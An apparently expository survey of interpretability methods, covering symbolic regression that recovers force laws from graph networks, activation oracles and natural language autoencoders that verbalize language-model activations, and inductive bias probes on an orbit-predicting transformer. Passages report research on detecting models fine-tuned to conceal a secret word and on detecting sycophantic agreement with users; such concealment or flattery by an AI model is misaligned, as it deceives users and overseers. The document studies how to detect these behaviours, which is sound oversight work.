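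In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave each message as many numbers as a force has components, two in a plane and three in space. They argued that the messages must then be equivalent to forces. Ignoring mass, let N be the function that the second network computes, and let e₁ and e₂ be the messages from two bodies that exert forces F₁ and F₂.

- If only one body is present, an accurate network must have N(e₁) = F₁ or N(e₂) = F₂.
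- If both are present, it must have N(e₁ + e₂) = F₁ + F₂.
- Therefore N(e₁ + e₂) = N(e₁) + N(e₂), which makes N a linear function.

If N can also be inverted, as it generally can when messages and forces have the same number of components, each message is a linear transformation of the force. The message may be stretched or rotated relative to the force, but it depends on distance in the same way. This argument assumes that the model's predictions are perfect for any number of bodies.

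With longer messages, the message function doesn't have to compute forces. It could pass on the other body's mass and position and leave the second network to compute the forces. Networks with longer messages did worse on systems with more bodies than the training systems had.

For a simulated force proportional to 1/r, symbolic regression on one of the message's numbers gave (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r², where m₂ is the other body's mass and Δx and Δy are the components of the separation. Δx/r gives only direction, so Δx/r² is the x component of a 1/r force. This is the only formula in the paper, and its force falls off more slowly than gravity, although the abstract reports the recovery of Newton's law of gravitation.

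Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, then compared four kinds of message on simulated forces that included a 1/r² attraction. In the table below, the first two numerical columns give results for the 1/r² attraction in two dimensions. R² measures how well the true force accounts for the message values. The last column covers four force laws, each in two and three dimensions.

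| Messages | Prediction error | R² | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no restriction | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0 of 8 |
| As many numbers as the force has components | 1.6 | 0.993 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their size | 1.2 | 0.990 | 6 of 8 |
| 100 numbers with random noise, penalty on the information they carry | 9.3 | 0.770 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted network predicted as well as the one with two-number messages, but the researchers recovered no force law from it. The network may still have encoded the force, because they examined only the message numbers that varied most. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) repeated the experiment in two dimensions with new software and fitted formulas to two message numbers for each of four forces. This time the unrestricted network gave the right form in four of the eight cases, although in three of those the formulas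 covered only one direction. A new variant, which removes the least variable message numbers during training, gave the right form in all eight.

Choosing a formula was not always straightforward. These are some of the candidates that Cranmer and colleagues got in 2020 for a 1/r² force:

| Formula for one message number | Length | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| −184Δy/r² | 8 | 914 |
| −142m₂Δy/r³ | 12 | 160 |
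| (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 20 | 18.4 |
| 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 22 | 18.0 |

An inverse-square force along y is proportional to Δy/r³, so every formula of length 12 or more has the right exponent. Under the usual rule, the length-12 formula scores only slightly higher than the length-20 formula (0.44 to 0.42), even though it leaves out the x direction and has almost nine times the error. A slightly different rule would have selected the length-20 formula.

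The network was essential to the search. When Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression directly on the motion of six bodies, they got a meaningless formula that fitted badly. They attribute the difference to the number of candidates. If the message function and the second network's function each have a billion candidate formulas, a direct search has to consider 10¹⁸ pairs. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, the search has to consider only two billion formulas.

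### The law of gravity from real orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the real solar system. They trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. The data gave positions and velocities every half hour, but no masses. In place of a mass, each body had one adjustable number, and the program divided the total force on the body by that number to get its acceleration.

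The researchers then fitted formulas to 500 examples of the force function's inputs and outputs. Out of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best score was

F = −G M₁M₂ r⃗ / r³,

where r⃗ is the arrow between the two bodies and r is its length. This is Newton's law, with a value of G close to the true one. The network's own estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers put the formula in place of the force function and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%.

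The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits began to drift from the real ones after several months, while the formula's stayed closer over the three years of test data. Cranmer and colleagues had found something similar in 2020 with simulated clumps of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the universe's matter. They trained a network to predict how dense each clump's surroundings were, leaving out the densest fifth. The network's average error was lower than the formula's on the training clumps (0.063 versus 0.081) but higher on the clumps left out (0.142 versus 0.089).

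The formula's greater accuracy is a reason for a physicist to prefer it, but it also shows that the formula doesn't describe the network exactly, because an exact description would make the same errors. Part of the formula's success comes from the search's preference for short expressions and from constants that the researchers refitted to the original data. An evaluator who wants to know what the network computes should therefore compare the formula with the network's outputs, including on inputs unlike the training data, as well as with the true values.

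### Formulas from general-purpose models

Most networks don't have a component set aside for forces, so one option is to fit formulas to their outputs. Vafa and colleagues did this with their orbit-predicting transformer and got force laws that made no physical sense and differed from one sample to another.

Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. For the product of two three-digit numbers, x₀ and x₁, the selection rule picked

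x₁ × (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)).

The plain product x₀x₁ was also on the frontier. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly multiplies correctly but makes some systematic errors. The formula is weak evidence about how the model multiplies, because they fitted it to the model's answers rather than its activations. Sine is one of the program's default operations and can imitate many irregular patterns, so there is little reason to think the model calculates the sine of a three-digit number.

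They also fitted formulas to the internal layers of another language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They compressed the input of each layer's main processing block to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then found a formula for each of the 8. With one block replaced, the model ran 2.4% faster and predicted text slightly worse. Most of the loss came from the compression, which did about as much damage without the formulas. Because nobody knows what the 32 numbers represent, formulas written in terms of them explain very little.

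### Why the equation is not unique

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine which concept a latent value represents. Suppose a network's output depends on a planet's distance from the sun, r. The network could store r, r² or 1/r², because later layers can convert any of these into the others. In general, a latent value may be φ(c(x)), where x is the input, c is the concept and φ is an unknown invertible function. Symbolic regression on the latent value fits φ and c combined. If φ is complicated, there may be no short formula to find.

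Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, get around this by using gradients. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which small changes to the input increase it fastest, together with the rate of increase. By the chain rule of calculus,

∇φ(c(x)) = φ′(c(x)) · ∇c(x).

The factor φ′ is a single number, so it can stretch the gradient or reverse it but cannot turn it in any other direction. For a planet at (3, 4), with the sun at the origin and r = 5, the gradients are:

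| Stored quantity | Gradient | Gradient scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| r² | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 1/r² | (−0.0096, −0.0128) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

All three gradients lie on the line through the sun and the planet. Patel and Wetzel calculate a latent value's gradient at many inputs, scale each one to length 1 and search for a formula whose scaled gradients match. The method can therefore rule out a quantity such as x + y, whose scaled gradient points in another direction, (0.71, 0.71).

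They tested the method on networks trained to judge whether two observations belonged together, for example because they came from the same particle's path. A network can do this by computing something that stays constant along a path, such as energy. For a particle on a spring, the search returned v² + x², which is twice the energy in their units. They report correct formulas in all 12 tests, but they chose the formula on each frontier that was closest to the known answer, which isn't possible when the answer is unknown. The correct formula often also had the steepest drop in error.

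In one test, a force that fell off as 1/r³ pulled a simulated particle towards a fixed centre. The search returned x₂v₁ − x₁v₂, which is the particle's angular momentum with the sign reversed. Angular momentum stays constant under any force towards a fixed centre, however the force varies with distance, so the exponent can't be inferred from this result.

Finding the exponent in Newton's law requires a link to a quantity whose scale is already fixed, such as acceleration, which can be calculated from positions and times. If doubling the distance cuts the acceleration to a quarter, the exponent is −2. Because a graph network adds its messages, this relationship also constrains the messages themselves. Suppose each message contained the distance r, and two equal masses pulled a planet from the same side. Masses at distances 1 and 2 would send messages adding up to 3, and so would two masses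 at distance 1.5. But the total pull is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 in the first case and 2/1.5² ≈ 0.89 in the second. The network that receives the sum would get 3 both times, so it couldn't produce both answers. Messages proportional to 1/r² don't have this problem.

With only one sun there is nothing to sum, and a latent value could be any reversible function of r. Li, Gu and Wu mention an earlier method, *Sir Isaac*, that identified gravity's hidden variable only up to an unknown power. Their own latent values were nearly linear in r, although the flexible network that converted them into distances could also have inverted other functions. The near-linearity may be partly due to the task, since the network had to output r.

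Other ambiguities remain even when the exponent is fixed. The formulas that Tan and colleagues recovered for 1/r and 1/r² forces omit the mass of the body being pulled, because the message function had computed an acceleration instead of a force. This works equally well, since the second network then doesn't need to divide by the mass. In another experiment, a network compressed ten measurements of a chaotic system into three latent values. The formulas for those values looked quite different from the system's textbook equations because the network had used different coordinates. After a linear change of coordinates, the formulas traced out the familiar shape of the system's motion.

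### What one sun cannot show

Some ambiguities come from the data and would remain with any network. If every orbit is around the same sun, the sun's mass M is always 1 in solar masses, so 1/r², M/r² and M²/r² fit every orbit equally well. At 1 AU from a star of two solar masses, they would give pulls of 1, 2 and 4, but the data contain no such star. A search that favours short formulas will return 1/r², which leaves out the mass.

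In the simulations in which Liu and colleagues probed for force, GM was 1 on every orbit. Li, Gu and Wu chose units in which GM disappears from the equation. A network trained on either set of orbits could represent the inverse-square dependence on distance, but it would have no evidence of how gravity depends on the mass of the central body.

In the real solar system, moons orbit planets and planets orbit the sun, so Lemos and colleagues had central bodies of many masses. The data still determine only the ratios of the masses, because doubling every mass and halving G leaves all the accelerations unchanged. The researchers therefore set the sun's mass to 1. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can be estimated only from the planet's pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons and hardly affect anything else in the data, so the estimates of their masses were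 poor.

### How much the designers supplied

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover Newton's law of gravitation only by building other physics into the network. They assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. The network calculated acceleration by dividing force by mass, following Newton's second law, and gave each pair equal and opposite forces, following his third. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so that no direction in space would be special. For the formula search, they supplied the distance r as a variable and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

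These choices account for much of the formula. Let v₁ and v₂ be the adjustable numbers of two bodies. The program calculates their accelerations as F/v₁ and F/v₂, with the same F in both. In the data, the acceleration that one body causes in another doesn't depend on the second body's mass. F must therefore contain a factor v₁ to cancel the v₁ in the denominator, and by the same reasoning a factor v₂, which makes it v₁v₂ times some function of distance. The network still had to learn that function and the values of the masses.

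The same question applies to the other successes. SciNet's sun-centred angles depended on the rule of constant change and on circular orbits. Li, Gu and Wu got mixtures of r and dr/dt by assuming a differential equation. To get the two quantities separately, they also had to assume that the equation was of second order, meaning that it describes an acceleration. Tan and colleagues supplied the most. They extracted exact formulas from networks trained on only ten data points, for systems such as a spring that slows down, but the training penalised any departure from the system's known equation, so the formulas were solutions to an equation the researchers had supplied.

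These results still have value despite their built-in assumptions. Lemos and colleagues point out that discovering any theory requires some assumptions, and theirs included neither the exponent nor the planets' masses. But the results are weaker evidence about networks without such structure. Tan and colleagues warn that an unconstrained network may split a single function across several components. No component would then have a short, meaningful formula, even if the network as a whole computed the force correctly. Failing to find a formula is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose model lacks a concept.

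## Turning a representation into a written explanation

Symbolic regression works only when a concept fits into a few numbers, but a sentence can describe a force, a plan or a suspicion about the user. A language model, called the decoder, can learn to write such sentences about the activations of another model, called the target. The decoder usually starts as a copy of the target, so that the two encode information in much the same way.

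A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. An activation is also a list of numbers, so a program can insert it into the decoder's prompt where a token's list would normally go. Decoders describe activations much better after training to do so.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders to answer questions about activations. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether a movie review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

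h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the program shrinks v to a twentieth of its size before adding it. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions to the target, such as what tone it had to adopt
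- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage that the activations came from.

About 600,000 examples were of the last kind, which is easy to produce because any text supplies its own answers.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on targets unlike any in the training set. These were copies of a model fine-tuned (trained further) to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. But it guessed even when it had little evidence, because its training hadn't taught it to express uncertainty.

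Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found that about half of the answers in one set of tests were too vague to be useful. When they asked an oracle to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written it, the oracle kept producing 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369.

### Natural language autoencoders

Some of an oracle's training questions, such as those about hidden instructions, need answers that researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by using two decoders that work in opposite directions. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Each training step goes as follows:

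1. Run the target on ordinary text and record the activation h at one token, typically about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Scale h to length 1.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, which writes several alternative explanations, each a few short paragraphs long.
3. Give each explanation z to the reconstructor, which sees nothing else and produces its own estimate of h.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and each estimate.
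5. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce that distance. Adjust the verbalizer's weights so that explanations with smaller errors become more likely.

If AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and explanations. The score that researchers report is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

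where h̄ is the average activation. This is R² applied to a whole activation instead of one quantity. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄ and the loss is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

Training cannot start from plain copies of the target, because a verbalizer that has never seen an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read snippets of text and summarized what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. The explanations begin as imitations of one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The FVE was typically 0.3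 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of the main training.

The method helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Explanations of its activations kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. In another experiment, they edited an explanation and used the edit to change the model's rhyme.

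### Why a false text can score perfectly

The loss doesn't measure whether a description is true. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for a planet near the sun and (0, 1) for a distant one. If the verbalizer writes "strong pull" for the first and "weak pull" for the second, and the reconstructor converts each phrase back correctly, the loss is 0. If the verbalizer swaps the two phrases and the reconstructor learns the swapped code, the loss is still 0, even though both descriptions are false.

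Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any consistent relabelling of the texts leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, provided the reconstructor undoes it. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a text is true when read in its ordinary sense. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point philosophically in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

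In practice, the warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text close to ordinary English. In early runs without a warm start, some explanations became garbled while the FVE rose. In the finished autoencoders, paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text rather than in a hidden code.

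Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did find codes in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording that a second, separately trained reconstructor could make little use of. Denamganaï also describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave an autoencoder a warm start on implausible claims. Its reconstructions were nearly as good as usual, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Ordinary explanations may therefore be plausible more because of the warm start than because of the reconstruction score.

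The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A text that correctly narrows these down to the first two is informative, but it doesn't lower the reconstructor's average error. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is either 0 or 4, an average of 2. Without the text, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better. Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and had it remove the noise, which is easier when the text rules out two candidates. On three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims.

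### How often the explanations are true

A confabulation is a false statement by a decoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by having a language model check each claim about the input text against that text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat over training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a specific source that was not in the passage. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

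Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three openly available models and got a less favourable result. As reconstruction improved, the explanations contained more useful information, but also more unsupported claims and writing defects. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. In one test, a language model read only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

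| Target model | Correct continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column probably overstates the number of falsehoods, since it includes anything that the input text neither states nor implies. A correct claim about what the target predicts will come next could count against the explanation. In both studies, though, better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful.

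Dingeto's results suggest why an explanation can be so informative yet so inaccurate. He replaced single claims in the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B with false ones, and the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of specific claims. He calls this a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. The reconstruction changed little when he paraphrased the explanations but got much worse when he masked their content words, so it depended on the gist.

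Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use the explanations to tell true from false. He wrote a short true account of a conversation and up to eight rivals, each with one or two claims altered. A language model then tried to pick the true account after reading only the explanation. Because the rivals' wording can give them away, he repeated the test with explanations from other conversations and calculated

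gain = (score − score with the wrong explanation) / (1 − score with the wrong explanation).

A gain of 0% means the right explanation didn't help, and 100% means a perfect score. The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% when the reader had the conversation itself. Explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

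This is a serious limitation for gravity. "The sun attracts the planet" is a theme, but the exponent in the force law and the role of the sun's mass are details, and these details are what most need an independent check.

### What explanations add to the input text

An explanation is of little use if it only repeats what anyone could read in the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age, when a book was written and an essay writer's native language. They removed documents that gave the answer away and phrased each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the document.

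The verbalizer's general knowledge probably doesn't explain this advantage, since it started as a copy of Qwen3-8B. It could have learned something from its warm start, which used summaries written by a stronger model. The documents did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, could infer the attributes from them far better than Qwen could.

In a second test, on reasoning, Qwen had to answer 4,913 mathematics problems without writing any steps. The verbalizer wrote five explanations of the activation just before the answer, and a judge decided whether any of them named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formulas (which link an equation's solutions to its coefficients). Scores rose over the first 100 training steps, then declined, even though the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the technique may help little with reconstruction,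 so longer training replaces it with information that helps more.

The test has a weakness, because a plausible technique may not be the one Qwen used. A verbalizer could mention Vieta's formulas just because it detects a quadratic equation in the activation. Similarly, "the inverse-square law" is a plausible technique for any problem about orbits.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding truth directly. For the last 50 training steps, a judge scored the accuracy of each explanation, and this score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Claims about the input became substantially more accurate, and most other abilities did not suffer. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations had fewer false claims mainly because they became vaguer. The judge could check claims only against the input and its likely continuations. Claims about the target's inner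 state did not affect the score, so the improvement may not extend to them. These are the claims an evaluator most wants to check. In the CHIVE study, explanations did not help predict how changing a prompt would alter a model's answers.

### Copying the nearby text

A decoder can give correct answers without describing anything the target model has computed. For example, it can recover the input from the activation and paraphrase it, which researchers call text inversion.

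In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether a decoder learns anything from a model's activations that it couldn't get from the input text. They used questions from earlier evaluations of decoders, such as which currency a country uses. A decoder with access to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time on average. An ordinary copy of the same model, which saw only the input text, also scored 64%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched the decoder's accuracy on several tasks.

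Autoencoder training also rewards copying the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full autoencoder. The full autoencoder's verbalizer, which received activations from 12 positions, copied 11 tokens in a row on average, while the standard version copied about 3.

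The cleanest test keeps the nearby text the same and changes what came before it. Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and found neutral phrases that occurred in the target's reasoning about both. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. In another test, they changed an earlier mistake in the reasoning so that the target retracted its answer for a different reason. Whenever the oracle's explanation changed correctly, the new explanation repeated a keyword from just before the tested tokens.

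Other results are hard to explain by copying. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a target's activations slightly towards pirate talk, an oracle detected the change while the text still looked normal to another model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers described targets that had learned to hide a word. The explanations contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions, even though the targets never output it and the verbalizers had been trained only on the original models. In some cases, however, hints in the text could have revealed the word.

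Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training questions to make copying less useful. A language model split a target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. They also asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed on it. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases still had an answer.

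Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the poor results for oracles come from the scoring. The oracles tend to answer "no", which hides differences in how strongly they lean towards "yes". On a test of whether a target was just agreeing with the user, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83. AUC is the chance that a real case gets a higher score than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who already used AUC on a similar test and got 0.60.

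### Supplying the answer from the decoder's own knowledge

The decoder is itself a language model, so it may be able to give the answer without using the activation. In Jakkli and colleagues' tests on topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle sometimes revealed more without an activation than with one.

Li and colleagues studied the problem by fine-tuning a target model on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. When the attributes matched what the names suggested, a decoder with no knowledge of the biographies got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, because the decoder had mostly been guessing from the names. When both the names and the attributes were made up, it got nothing right.

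The decoder was then taught a set of made-up facts. Its average accuracy was 24% on a target that had learned the same facts and 27% on a target that had never seen them, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Some correct answers would be luck, since each attribute had at most ten options.

Karvonen and colleagues later got a more encouraging result with their own version of the shuffled biographies. Their oracles had trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned the facts in training. The oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time on open models, up from about 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. Some information therefore passed from the target's activations into the answers.

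Any decoder based on a modern language model was trained on many statements of Newton's law of gravitation. If it detects only that an activation concerns a planet, it can still write a correct sentence about masses and the inverse square of the distance. The sentence would be the same whether the target model had represented the law, an ellipse or just the word "planet".

### Controls for a test of gravity

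A test of a decoder on gravity should make the decoder's own knowledge give the wrong answer. A researcher could invent solar systems with different force laws, such as a pull that falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r², and fine-tune a copy of a language model on each system. The training text should contain only positions and periods, because a target model that has read the law could repeat it.

For a circular orbit under the invented law, k/r = v²/r, where k is a constant. The speed v is then the same at every distance, so the period is proportional to r. If a planet at 1 AU takes one year, a planet at 4 AU takes four years instead of the eight it would take around the sun. The researcher should first check that the target predicts four years. If it doesn't, it hasn't learned the law, so it has no representation of the law to decode.

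The decoder should train only on the original model. The researcher would then give it activations from prompts that contain little more than the name of the invented system, ask how the pull changes with distance, and run these controls:

| Control | Result that would count against the decoder |
|---|---|
| Fictional force law | It answers "inverse square" for the 1/r system |
| No activation | It answers just as accurately |
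| Activation from a system with another law | Its answer stays the same |
| Input text only, given to an ordinary copy of the original model | The copy is just as accurate |
| Same nearby text, different law earlier in the prompt | Its answer stays the same |

If four laws are tested equally often, a decoder that always answers "inverse square" is right 25% of the time. It scores the same with activations from the wrong systems, so its gain by Denamganaï's formula is 0. A decoder that scores 70% with the right activations and 25% with the wrong ones has a gain of 0.45/0.75, or 60%.

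No published study of this kind appears to use a fictional force law. The closest equivalent is the set of invented biographies used by Li and colleagues, and the other controls have all been tried on other subjects. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later paper on the experiments of Jakkli and colleagues, recommends the no-activation control as a standard check.

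The test would be harder to run on the orbit-predicting networks of the earlier sections, because they cannot write text and so cannot be turned into decoders. A decoder built from a different family of models has to learn an unfamiliar way of encoding information. When Li and colleagues trained such a decoder on Llama's activations, it scored 0% on the currency questions, compared with 79% for a decoder built from Llama itself.

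A decoder could also fail the test even if the target represents the law. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint and looked for signs that the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint. If an explanation doesn't mention the 1/r law, a researcher should therefore try a probe before concluding that the target doesn't represent it.

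## Testing the representation on new tasks

Probes, formulas and written explanations all describe a network as it is after training. Vafa and colleagues tested what a trained network learns next by giving it small new tasks and looking at how it filled in the answers it had not seen.

They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other when performance is averaged over every function that could have produced the data. A learner can therefore do well only when the data come from the kinds of functions it tends to settle on. This tendency is its inductive bias. A physicist who knows the sun's pull at two distances will predict the pull at other distances with an inverse-square curve, while someone who knows no physics might draw a straight line. If a network has learned Newton's law of gravity, it should make the same predictions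 as the physicist.

### Two scores for a world with a few states

In this framework, a proposed world model is a rule that assigns every input to a state. The test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, goes as follows:

1. Make a small dataset whose labels depend only on the state, for example by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on it.
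3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many datasets, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Unlike a linear probe, this test changes the network's weights. It also doesn't measure accuracy. If a dataset has no example from some state, the network can give inputs in that state either label, as long as they all get the same one.

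The first score, R-IB (inductive bias towards respecting state), is how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. The second, D-IB (inductive bias towards distinguishing state), is how often two inputs in different states get different predictions.

One of the worlds that Vafa and colleagues used is a row of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) reports Vafa's comparison with a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". A listener has to work out from the calls which pad it is on. Suppose there are two pads and the frog starts on pad 1. In dataset 1, pad 1 has the label 0 and pad 2 has the label 1. Dataset 2 reverses the labels, and dataset 3 gives both pads a 1. An invented network makes these predictions:

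| Calls so far | Pad | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of inputs share a pad, which makes six comparisons over the three datasets. The predictions agree in all of them except the pair on pad 2 in dataset 2, so R-IB is 5/6, or 0.83. Four pairs are on different pads, which makes 12 comparisons. The predictions differ in four of these for dataset 1, two for dataset 2 and none for dataset 3, so D-IB is 6/12, or 0.5.

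A network that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so a high R-IB isn't enough alone. Even a flawless network would have a D-IB of only 8/12 here, because the pads share a label in dataset 3. Over many random datasets, the pads would share a label half the time, so a flawless network's D-IB would average 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Doubling D-IB would put it on this scale, and doubling R-IB and then subtracting 1 would do the same for R-IB. After rescaling, a network that guesses at random gets an R-IB of 0 but a D-IB of 1, so a high D-IB means little when R-IB is low.

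### The general version and its ideal learner

Planets almost never share exactly the same position and velocity, so for orbits the test has to ask whether similar states get similar predictions. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. In the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues measured how well the prediction for one input matches the prediction for another:

I(x₁, x₂) = −average over datasets of (m_D(x₁) − m_D(x₂))²

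The general definition also allows a function that converts one prediction into the other before the comparison.

The researchers also calculated I for an ideal learner, or oracle, to find out how large it should be. The oracle gets the true state instead of the raw positions, and it fits each dataset with the best function from a set the researchers allow. Suppose that on two datasets the oracle predicts 1.0 and 2.0 for one orbit and 1.1 and 1.9 for another. The oracle's I for this pair is −0.01, so the two orbits are in similar states. If the network predicts 1.0 and 2.0 for the first orbit but 2.0 and 1.0 for the second, its I is −1. When the network's values are plotted against the oracle's, they form a diagonal line if the network extrapolates as the oracle does. This pair would fall far below that line.

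### The orbit experiment

The network was a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights and biases). It was trained on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. On new solar systems, its R² for positions was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays put. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

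For the inductive bias probe, the state consisted of six numbers giving the relative position, relative velocity and two masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each and labeled every example with a weighted sum of these numbers. After fine-tuning, the network gave similar predictions for some orbits in very different states and different predictions for some in nearly the same state. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, gave much the same result, even when it was tested on other points on the orbits that had supplied the labels.

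They then fine-tuned the first network to predict force. On the eight planets of our solar system, with 1% of the true force vectors as training data, its predictions were often wrong in both size and direction. An oracle that averaged the forces of the two most similar known states did well with the same labels.

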